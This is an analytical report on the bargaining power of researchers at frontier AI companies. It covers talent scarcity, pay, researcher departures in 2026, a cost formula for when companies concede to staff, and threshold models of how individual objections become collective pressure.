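# Employee leverage at frontier AI companies: scarce talent, the cost of firing dissenters, and when leverage fails

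## What employee leverage means and who has it

Employee leverage is the ability of staff to harm their employer if it refuses a demand, while withstanding the harm the dispute does to them. It matters beyond the workplace at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few researchers know how to build such models, and the companies compete hard to hire them. Some of these researchers object to what their employers build, who buys it or how fast the work proceeds.

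The best-known frontier AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Researchers United?*, an early-2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, also lists Microsoft, Mistral, Databricks and xAI. To make a frontier model, a company first pretrains a neural network on an enormous body of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. It then trains the network further to make an assistant, or an agent that can carry out tasks. Staff test the result, and the company sells it to the public, businesses and governments. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so people who know how to make the training succeed are worth a great deal to whoever pays for the chips.

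Disputes over conduct arise partly because the companies describe their own technology as dangerous. In the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The prospectus also covers a fight with the US government over Anthropic's refusal to open its models to every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic expects the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts rule.

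### Bargaining power and outside options

In labour economics, a party's bargaining power depends on how much it can make disagreement cost the other side and how far it can limit its own costs. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis give this account in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* (2010), starting from an older definition of bargaining power as being able to get the other side to agree to what one wants. Belfield (2020) applied their idea to AI researchers in *Activism by the AI Community*, writing that a party has bargaining power if it can "impose costs on the other side for failing to agree" and can avoid or absorb its own costs.

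Employees have leverage when their leaving would hurt the company and they are able to leave. A researcher whose departure would set a model back by months has little leverage if a visa or a mortgage keeps them from quitting. Someone with enough savings to sit out any dispute also has little leverage if the company can fill the post within a week.

In most workplaces, the employer has more power than the employee, an imbalance that the Economic Policy Institute's *Unequal Power* project treats as inherent in employment. Top AI researchers appear to be an exception. Belfield quotes a 2019 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagree with. Hassabis reasoned that each researcher had a lot of power because there were too few of them to meet demand.

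How much power an employee has depends on both sides' outside options, meaning the best alternative each has if they part. A researcher may have a rival's offer, a start-up or a university post. The company's alternative is the best available successor, minus the delay and lost knowledge that come with replacing someone.

The salary a researcher can negotiate depends on both sides' outside options. Suppose that a researcher's work brings a company $10 million a year, and that the best successor would leave the company $4 million better off after salary. The company will then pay up to $6 million to keep the researcher. If a rival offers $5 million, and the researcher cares only about money, both sides will prefer any salary between $5 million and $6 million to parting. A higher rival offer would raise the bottom of that range, while a better supply of successors would lower the top.

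Having leverage is different from using it. *Power Processes in Bargaining*, a theoretical article, treats power as a capability that comes from the structure of a relationship, and the use of power as a choice between conciliatory and hostile tactics. One of its propositions is that the more total power there is in a relationship, the more the parties use conciliatory tactics. If that holds at AI companies, much leverage never becomes visible. For example, a manager might drop a plan because the team would hate it, without anyone writing a petition. This makes claims about quiet influence hard to check.

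### Which staff have leverage

Senior model-building researchers choose a network's design, its training data and its training method. Few people have done this at the largest scale, and much of what they know comes from experiments their employers never published. If one of them leaves mid-project, the next model may be late or worse, and a competitor may gain the knowledge. Research engineers, who keep training running across huge clusters of chips, can be nearly as hard to replace. The Brookings commentary compares the work at these labs to a scientist's. The work often requires doctoral-level training, which takes years, whereas thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary software company.

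Safety researchers study whether models behave as their developers intend, and test them for dangerous abilities. Losing one may not delay any of the company's products, and might even bring a release forward if that person was asking for more tests. Safety researchers' leverage therefore has to come mostly from other sources. One who resigns in public can damage the company's reputation with staff, recruits, customers, investors and governments. A company that has promised to test its models before release also needs people who can do the testing. This contrast with model builders follows from the definition of leverage, but individual cases can differ. For example, methods that safety researchers developed to make models follow human wishes now help companies make products that customers will pay for, and the people who run those methods are hard to spare.

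Policy staff work out the company's positions towards governments, and product staff decide what it offers customers. Both may hear of a contract or launch early, which helps if they want to object, but many other people could do their jobs. Contractors who write and rate training examples usually have the least individual power. Belfield notes that the Tech Workers Coalition, an organising group, has stressed the gap between a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning and a gig worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

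American labour law does little for either of them. The statute that protects union organising excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and the courts, as Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain, have also excluded managerial employees. A senior researcher who runs a team may therefore have great individual power but no statutory right to bargain collectively.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for how dissatisfied people respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, or credibly threatening to leave. Voice means trying to change a bad situation rather than escape it. At a company, voice covers private objections, petitions, union activity, public criticism and refusal of work. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people hesitate to leave, which gives voice time to take effect.

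Exit and voice affect each other. Managers listen more closely to people who could go elsewhere. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem may leave first, and the company then loses its most determined critics. An AI researcher with three job offers is more likely to be heard when objecting, but is also more tempted to leave without objecting. Loyalty can also either encourage or discourage objections. An employee who believes that the company is more careful than its rivals may stay and argue, or may keep quiet for fear of helping a worse competitor.

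Resigning can itself be a way to speak out. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote publicly that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Coxon left the AI industry, and the head of Anthropic's alignment science team agreed with the warning the next day. Although no rival gained a researcher, the resignation had force because Anthropic lost one and the public heard the warning.

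Most staff of American AI companies work at will, the default in every US state except Montana. Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless the reason is illegal, such as racial discrimination or retaliation for a report that a statute protects. A researcher can therefore leave for a competitor immediately. The at-will rule gives no general protection to objectors, meaning employees who oppose a company decision on moral or safety grounds, so the company can dismiss them without proving misconduct. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, requires an employer to have a fair reason for dismissal once an employee has served a qualifying period.

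AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares, which employees typically earn in instalments over several years. Unearned shares make leaving expensive, while shares that an employee already owns and can sell make it easier by providing savings to live on during a dispute. When Anthropic first filed to go public, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* noted that a listing could let some employees sell equity they had earned. Either way, an employee who objects has a financial stake in the company's success, including its success with the product or customer in dispute.

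### Pay, conduct and who runs the company

Staff can use leverage to seek better pay or to change what the company builds, whom it sells to and how carefully it proceeds. Occasionally they use it to decide who runs the company. In their 1984 book *What Do Unions Do?*, Richard Freeman and James Medoff made a related distinction between a union's power to raise wages and its role as a collective voice. Belfield considers collective voice more relevant to AI researchers. Economic theory has more to offer on wages because, as Dau-Schmidt and Ellis observe, almost all models of collective bargaining deal with wages alone.

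An employee who can win a raise doesn't necessarily have the power to change what the company does, and the invented figures show one reason. If the researcher leaves a job paying $5 million, the company loses $1 million a year, which is enough to win a raise. Suppose the researcher instead threatens to leave unless the company gives up a military contract that earns $50 million a year. The threat is just as credible, but the company would lose fifty times as much by giving up the contract as by losing the researcher. Fifty researchers making the threat together would match the value of the contract. Fewer might be enough, because replacements run out and a half-staffed team may fail to finish the model.

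Pay can also use up leverage. At a salary of $6 million, the company is no worse off with the successor, so it loses nothing when the researcher leaves. In this simple picture, a researcher whose salary already reflects the full value of their scarcity has no leverage left to press the company on anything else. A researcher who accepts less than the market would pay keeps some leverage.

Asking an employer to change its conduct also differs from asking for a raise in ways unrelated to cost. A raise can be given privately to one person, while a change of conduct binds everyone, including colleagues who liked the old policy, and future objectors learn from it that pressure works. All the staff who wanted the change benefit whether or not they took any risk for it, so each is tempted to let others do the campaigning. Outside options are also weaker, because a rival can match a salary, but moving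 there doesn't resolve an objection to a customer if every rival sells to the same one. Even if the employer gives way, another company may take the work.

However, some demands about conduct are easy to grant. An extra round of testing or permission to publish a paper may be a small burden on the company and matter a lot to a researcher, who may get further with such a request than with one for money.

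Control of the company is separate from leverage, because law and corporate charters assign it to particular people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock, separate from the shares they earn as pay, that carries no right to profits and lets them vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, employees' votes can matter a great deal, but only when the founders want the same thing.

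Employees can have more power over leadership than any charter gives them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman was back within days. The Brookings commentary cites this as evidence that researchers have more power than their bosses' fame suggests. It also cites pushback against military contracts, open letters on whistleblower protection, and revolts that led to new oversight bodies. It calls these researchers possibly "the most powerful workforce in modern history" and reports that lab executives agree in private. Readers can't check those conversations, and a list of successes doesn't show how often staff tried and failed.

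The same commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a risky model, that executives control the budgets, and that when people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others replace them. It suggests giving staff more formal power, such as a director they elect or a works council, a body through which employees advise management. OpenAI's staff had neither in 2023, but the company could not do without their skills, and nearly all of them demanded the return of the chief executive. An employee who wants the company to turn down a contract or delay a model may have the same scarce skills but face opposition from management and divided colleagues. Scarcity may therefore give staff a say in a company's conduct only under certain conditions.

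## Why a small group of researchers is hard to replace

Replacing a researcher is expensive when the best available successor is slightly worse and the difference affects a very large business. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, uses this idea to explain why pay in the field varies so much. Epoch AI estimates that a few people at frontier AI companies earn more than $30 million a year. Most of their colleagues earn around $1 million, and a university postdoc earns about $50,000. The highest-paid researchers therefore earn hundreds of times as much as a postdoc, but a much smaller difference in ability could produce that gap.

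### The superstar effect

What the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect arises when one person's work can reach a big market and hiring more people is a poor substitute for hiring better ones. American actors, whose films can reach millions of viewers, earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation at the 90th percentile. The same ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers, who serve one client at a time.

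One improvement by an AI researcher could benefit an enormous number of users. ChatGPT had almost a billion when Epoch AI published its essay in May 2026, and a handful of models served all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one researcher's ideas bring in 0.1 percent more revenue than the next-best researcher's would. The difference is worth $40 million a year to a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, but only $40,000 to one with $40 million.

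Companies can't easily make up the difference by hiring more people, because they have too few chips to test every idea. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of the ten, and a very good researcher from two. Adding a second very good researcher hardly helps, since both gain the same two insights. The example depends on the two having the same ideas, and if their ideas differed, together they might match the superstar.

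Competition between the companies makes small advantages more valuable. If executives think that the first company to automate much of human work will earn trillions of dollars a year, they will pay a great deal to improve their chances slightly.

Nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so the theory is hard to test, and Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may misjudge how much quality matters. Even a mistaken belief that it matters a lot would give researchers leverage, because executives make concessions according to what they expect to lose. Leverage also depends on the rest of the team, since a company that already employs many superstars may lose little when one leaves.

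### Recipes, failed experiments and teams

When a researcher leaves, the company also loses knowledge, some of it tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully write it down. Chinese researchers call theirs a "recipe", according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the hiring war in China. The recipe includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the order of training stages and many small tricks. Researchers learn it by trial and error, and one full experiment on a large model can cost more than 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million) in computing power. A rival that hires the right person can skip some of those experiments.

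A team knows which ideas it has already tried without success, and a successor who doesn't may spend money trying them again. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research programmes also depend on trust and on people who have worked together for a long time. Frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain.

Long-serving staff are rare at companies that grow quickly. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites People in AI's data on AI staff, in which the median tenure of an Anthropic researcher is 0.8 years and the net growth of the company's research staff is about 150 percent. The short tenure may reflect hiring rather than departures, since if a staff grows by 150 percent in a year, at least three in five of its members arrived during that year. Either way, few people remember how the company built its earlier models,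 and those few are probably harder to replace than their job titles suggest.

However, knowledge of this kind doesn't stay secret for long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. Researchers spread this knowledge when they change jobs, and their new employers gain people who can later replace someone else. The whole group therefore becomes a little less scarce when researchers use the outside options that give them leverage.

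A researcher's leverage is probably greatest in the months before a model is finished, when a successor would have no time to catch up. Google may have had this problem in 2026. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) cites an Axios report that Google delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model partly because of low morale and staff departures. Nobody outside Google can tell how much either contributed to the delay.

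### How many people can build a frontier model

Estimates of how many people can build frontier models are rough. In early 2025 Naveen Rao, who then led AI at the software company Databricks, put the number at fewer than 1,000 researchers. TheBlaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future* quotes him as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise, though the two figures may refer to different levels of skill. The higher estimate is nearly two years old, and the companies have since given many more people experience with large models.

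A headhunter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining project. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. Both know the market first-hand, although a headhunter gets more business when employers believe candidates are rare.

Official statistics cover a much wider group than the few researchers who are hard to replace. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, counted 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 1,484 in computer science awarded by American universities in 2022. Between 2015 and 2022, job postings for AI software work grew by 31.7 percent a year, while relevant doctorates grew by 2.9 percent. But a doctorate is a poor measure of who can build a model, because mathematicians and physicists move into the field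 and OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school.

Thousands of people could probably learn to do frontier research, but far fewer have led a training run on tens of thousands of chips, because only a few companies own enough chips to offer that experience. These companies therefore control part of the supply of experienced researchers. An executive who worries about depending on three people can let ten others help run the next project, though the newcomers may make expensive mistakes or take their training to a competitor.

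### What companies pay

Reported pay rose sharply in 2025. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, May 2024) put the top of the range for experienced researchers and engineers at $10 million. A year later, Meta offered recruits for a new laboratory up to $300 million over four years (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*). Some of that money was available much sooner than shares at other companies would have been. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later.

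The companies dispute some of the largest figures. 宁明亮Seerning reports that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number combined several kinds of pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Rivals have reasons to exaggerate each other's offers, and a reported total may include shares the recruit will never collect.

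Averages across a whole company are more reliable. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or some $6 billion across about 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The awards equaled 46.2 percent of the company's revenue. After adjusting for inflation, the average was about six times what Google's staff received around the time Google went public. CTech reported that OpenAI also paid one-time bonuses to research and engineering staff in August 2025, some worth several million dollars.

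Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in a single quarter, or $107,000 per worker each month, according to the latest figures, from Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That is nearly $1.3 million a year for each of about 5,300 people, most of whom are presumably not star researchers.

Anthropic spends far less on staff than on computing. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than a century of staff costs at the current rate. The comparison is rough, because the commitments run over several years and the payroll will grow, but it helps explain the high offers. A researcher who prevents one failed training run, or gets slightly more out of the company's chips, may save enough to cover several years of salary.

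宁明亮Seerning concludes from the same arithmetic that a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival got the researcher, and that the extra pay goes with whichever job is currently the bottleneck. When the bottleneck moves, a researcher's market value changes even if their ability hasn't. Pay also depends on how much cash companies have for chips and staff together. If this is right, researchers could lose leverage for reasons unrelated to their ability.

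### The moves of 2026

Recent moves show how quickly a well-known researcher can find another job. Three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and at least two more researchers were reportedly leaving the same week. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion the previous summer. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman (2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*) that the departures were more about money than anything else, but also described frustration inside the company about its product plans. Kahn and Goldman suggest that the start-up also had trouble getting enough chips.

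The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines, reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told OpenAI's staff in writing that Zoph had talked to Murati two days earlier about possibly leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns. Firing is a weak threat against someone a rival already wants. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Zoph the same day.

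In June, Google lost two famous researchers in the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's language models, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, then joined Anthropic too (新智元, 2026, *Anthropic CEO急了*). A company that lets one senior researcher go may therefore lose some of that person's colleagues as well.

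Shazeer had left Google once before. In 2021 Google refused to release a chatbot that Shazeer and a colleague had built, and Shazeer left to found Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back as a co-leader of Gemini, its main family of models. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) notes that the second stay lasted less than two years. Shazeer is a rare case of a researcher who left over a product decision and came back with more power. But Shazeer had wanted Google to release the chatbot, and scarcity also gives influence to researchers who want their company to move faster.

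Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, announced in late July that she was leaving, saying the role was taking a toll on her health. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. In August, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, left after 27 years to found a company called Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. According to 万, Google tried and failed to keep them, then planned to invest in the new company and sell it cloud services. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost more than a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of market value during trading after the news, although one day's share price is an unreliable measure of what a company has lost.

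Most people in AI research have fewer choices than Dean or Shazeer, and the need for chips limited even their alternatives. A start-up has to buy or rent chips, often from the companies its founders have just left, and few established companies have enough. A researcher who objects to a customer that all of these companies serve therefore has few places to go.

### When a company gives way

A simple formula can describe when it makes financial sense for a company to accept a demand from its staff. The company gives way when

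**p × n × r + d > v**

Here n is the number of people who say they would leave, and p is the probability that they do. The cost of replacing each person is r, which covers the price of a successor, the delay and the lost knowledge, minus the salary the company no longer pays. The reputational cost of refusing is d, and v is the value of what the company would give up by agreeing, such as the profit on a contract. The left side is the company's expected loss from refusing, and the right side is its loss from agreeing.

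In an example with invented figures, staff threaten to quit unless their company drops a contract worth $500 million. Refusing would do $100 million of harm to the company's reputation, and replacing each person who leaves would cost $20 million. Executives think there is an even chance that the threat is real, so each person who joins it adds $10 million to the expected cost of refusing. For that cost to exceed the contract's value, the expected cost of replacing staff must be more than $400 million, which means more than 40 people must join.

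The number of people who must threaten to resign is sensitive to each assumption. If executives think there is only a one in four chance that people will leave, more than 80 are needed. For safety staff whose departure would cost $2 million each, the number rises to more than 400, unless their resignations would do much greater harm to the company's reputation. At a reputational cost of $300 million, 21 of the original researchers would be enough. If the contract were worth only $90 million, the company would do better to drop it even if nobody threatened to resign.

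The formula treats reputational cost as fixed, but a walkout by 50 people attracts more attention than one by five. If each person who joins adds another $6 million of reputational harm, the number needed falls from more than 40 to more than 25. Replacement cost may also rise with the number who leave. A team can usually cover for one missing colleague, but losing ten could stop the project, and the company would have to fill all ten positions from the same small pool of candidates. People may also be more willing to resign when their colleagues do, which would make p rise with n.

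Other omitted factors make the company less likely to give way. Executives may fear that one concession will lead to further demands. A powerful customer may punish a company that backs out of a contract. The company can also offer a compromise or pay people to stay.

Paying people to stay can reverse the result. In the same invented example, suppose that 60 people are ready to leave, so refusing their demand would cost an expected $700 million. If each would drop the threat for $5 million, the company could spend $300 million on bonuses, accept $100 million of reputational harm and keep the $500 million contract. With bonuses of that size, giving way would be cheaper only if more than 80 people threatened to leave. OpenAI's largest bonuses in 2025 were about this size, although it paid them to fend off recruiters. The calculation fails if the staff won't accept money to drop their objection.

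### Does high pay mean power over conduct?

High pay shows that companies compete hard for these researchers. It is weaker evidence that the researchers can change what a company does, partly because high pay can reduce their leverage. If a recruit with a Meta package of $300 million over four years leaves, Meta loses the work but saves $75 million a year, so the replacement cost in the formula could be much smaller than the salary.

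Money also affects who takes these jobs. An anonymous source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new staff coming for the money rather than the mission. This is a single account, with no estimate of how many such people there are, but the worry is plausible at a company whose average worker costs more than a million dollars a year. Some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either went public, and some fear that AI will soon do enough of their work to end their pay premium. Both groups have a reason to avoid a dispute now.

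High pay can also make it easier to leave. An employee who has already made $10 million can afford to resign on principle, which few workers in other industries can do. But wealth doesn't guarantee that anyone will resign. A financial adviser told Axios that even engineers with large shareholdings keep asking what would happen if their good fortune ended.

Moves between companies offer some evidence about what researchers use their leverage for. About 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta in a year, according to 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*. Reports of the best-known departures mention pay, chips, product plans and the slowness of large companies more often than objections to a customer or to careless development. Top researchers also told Axios that they care about influence over what their company builds. Employers can often satisfy that wish by giving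 a researcher a team and a share of the chips, without changing any policy that other staff dislike.

Some researchers choose an employer for its conduct. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month to do almost the same job. Lazzaro took this as a sign that a company's record on safety was starting to matter in recruitment. Consistent with that, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks AI staff, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI, according to 钟. But Anthropic's rapid growth and the prospect of valuable shares could also explain much of the difference.

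If a good reputation attracts researchers, a company has a reason to listen to objectors even when none of them threatens to leave. That reason weakens as more recruits come for the money. In the invented example, the company would drop the contract only if more than 40 people were ready to resign. If 70 people on a team of 100 would never resign over a contract, at most 30 would join the threat, and the company could keep the contract no matter how much it paid the team.

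## How individual bargaining power becomes collective pressure

In the invented example, the company would give up its $500 million contract only if more than 40 researchers threatened to resign. That calculation included $100 million of harm to the company's reputation and an even chance that the threat was real. A researcher who resigned alone would lose a job without stopping the contract. At least 41 would have to act together, and each would have to decide whether to join before knowing how many others would.

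The first person to speak takes the biggest risk. Replacing one dismissed critic costs the company $20 million, while replacing 41 would cost $820 million, more than the contract is worth. Everyone has a reason to wait until others have signed, and if everyone waits, nobody signs. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it can happen even when all the staff oppose the contract and would threaten to resign if enough colleagues did the same.

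### Thresholds for joining

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how the outcome of collective action depends on each person's threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model also covers strikes. Teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with tenure, because a school can dismiss them more easily.

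Suppose 100 researchers are deciding whether to sign a letter, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must sign first. One researcher has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 signs, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Their two signatures are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 sign.

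If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still signs, but nobody else is willing to join a letter with only one name on it. The letter ends with one signature, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An executive who saw the two letters would probably conclude that one company had a united staff and the other had a lone malcontent. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what their group does, because two nearly identical groups can behave so differently.

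The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of staff whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have signed after t rounds. The share who have signed after the next round is then

**r(t + 1) = F(r(t))**

Signing stops when F(r) = r, because everyone willing to sign at that point already has. In the original group, 2 percent of staff have a threshold of 1 percent or lower, so a second person follows the first. In the changed group, only the first signer, who makes up 1 percent of staff, has a threshold that low, so nobody follows.

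Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in the model makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the changed group, somebody with a threshold of 2 might sign on impulse after seeing one name, and everyone else would follow.

An organiser can also produce that second signature deliberately. If the first researcher persuades one colleague with a threshold of 2 to sign early, all the others eventually join. Private conversations before a letter circulates are therefore very valuable. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), Kaitlin Cort, who founded an organising group for tech workers, says some people come to her with an idea and no support, while others have already spoken quietly to ten or more colleagues and are ready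 to act.

### Verified, anonymous and senior signatures

The way organisers collect signatures can change how many people sign. Staff respond only to signatures they believe are real. If they assume that half the names on an open web form are fake, the researcher with a threshold of 1 will wait for two names, and even the original group will stop at one signature. Organisers can avoid this by checking that each signer works at the company and publishing the verified total. Verification also makes the threat more credible to executives. But if organisers verify signers through work email, the employer may be able to see who signed.

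Anonymous signing lowers the risk of joining, because the organiser confirms that each signer is an employee but keeps the name private. If this lowers everyone's threshold by one, all 100 people in the changed group sign.

Anonymity is most valuable to employees who have the most to lose. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. Interviewees said that colleagues on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's immigration status to an employer, were cautious about supporting a union publicly because they feared retaliation and deportation. One engineer worried that the company's productivity software recorded every keystroke, so managers could look up who had typed "union". *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of organisers' privacy practices, found that the move to online communication created both new opportunities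 and new risks for them. According to Bansal, Meta began recording some employees' keystrokes and mouse movements in 2026 to train AI models. Records like these could also expose an organiser.

However, hidden names are less persuasive. Two organisers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed said that visible support made others more comfortable joining, and one of the two had changed their own mind after seeing colleagues' messages on Slack. Executives also can't tell from an anonymous list whether the signers are hard to replace. A letter can include names from people who feel secure and verified anonymous signatures from those who don't.

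A senior signer can count for more than one person. When a well-known researcher signs, colleagues learn that punishing the signers would hurt the company, and they may expect executives to take the letter seriously. In the changed group, everyone else follows if the first signer is senior enough to count as two people. Senior researchers also usually have better outside options than new recruits, so they may risk less by signing, even though their signatures help more.

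### Belfield's five factors in 2020 and 2026

Belfield studied the conditions under which AI researchers put pressure on their employers between 2013 and 2019. They had some clear successes, such as Google's decision not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Belfield found that four of five factors taken from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis favoured the researchers. Hassabis's 2019 remark about researchers voting with their feet reflected the same conditions, since he assumed that they were scarce and could easily leave.

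Employees' leverage depended partly on the company's product. Belfield argued that software needs constant maintenance, so managers can't build up a stock to sell during a dispute. Companies that serve the public also have to care about public opinion. By this reasoning, Google was more exposed to pressure than Palantir, which relies on a few large clients. Frontier AI companies now have both kinds of customer, and their chatbots depend more on the public's goodwill than their sales to businesses and governments do. A finished model can also keep earning money while researchers withhold their work, at least until a competitor releases a better one.

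Belfield thought the structure of bargaining weakened employees' position, because few belonged to a union and non-disclosure agreements restricted what they could say, even after leaving. This has changed little. Emily Mazo, who studies collective action in the industry at Columbia University, told Bansal that union membership in the private tech sector is just under 6 percent. Union organising has progressed further in Britain, where Google DeepMind staff voted to unionise in May 2026 and Meta employees were joining a union a few weeks later.

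The technology of production determines whether a company can operate without its usual staff. In 2020, AI companies depended on highly skilled people and couldn't run on a skeleton crew, though Belfield thought this might change if they moved from research towards routine implementation. This factor probably gives researchers who lead large training runs more leverage than it did then, because a failed run now wastes far more money. Ordinary programmers get less leverage from it than they did, as their employers increasingly say that AI can do their work.

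General economic conditions affect how easily a company can replace employees. Estimates of the world's AI talent around 2019 ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and high salaries suggested a shortage. Belfield expected universities and online courses to train many more people, but was unsure whether demand would grow even faster.

Since then, pay for the best-known researchers has risen enormously, while tech companies laid off close to 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and June 2026. Dan Freedman, who has been a software engineer at Google for 14 years, told Bansal that people there used to have several alternatives and no longer do.

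The last factor was employees' commitment to collective action. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. Commitment is harder to judge in 2026. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the recording of their computer use, and the company then made a modest concession, letting employees pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. But the dispute concerned the signers' own working conditions, so it is weak evidence of how many would take risks to oppose a customer or a dangerous model.

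Belfield left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether AI researchers would remain cohesive. So far, demand for people who can build frontier models has outgrown supply. It is still unclear whether researchers will remain cohesive. In 2020 many of them knew each other from the same small conferences, and Belfield worried that newcomers would not absorb the same norms. The companies have since hired very quickly, which is the situation that worried Belfield. But Belfield also thought that university courses on AI ethics could make the next generation more willing to object.

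### What studies of tech organising have found

Most research on organising in the industry covers large technology companies rather than frontier AI researchers. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) assembled a data set of workplace activism and found that protests over social issues often came before campaigns over pay and conditions. Labour activism was more likely at a company six months to a year after its employees took part in social activism. The paper attributes this to the solidarity created by protesting together and the conflict created by management's response. The regression can't fully rule out a common cause, such as managers who handle every kind of complaint badly.

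Mazo described the same history to Bansal as a series of waves. From about 2014 to 2019, employees organised mainly around outside issues, including immigration policy and government contracts. Most faced retaliation or got no response, and concluded that they and their bosses had different goals. From 2019 to 2022 they turned to their own working conditions, for example by sharing salary information and forming unions. If this is right, even a failed protest could make a later one easier, because participants learn whom they can count on.

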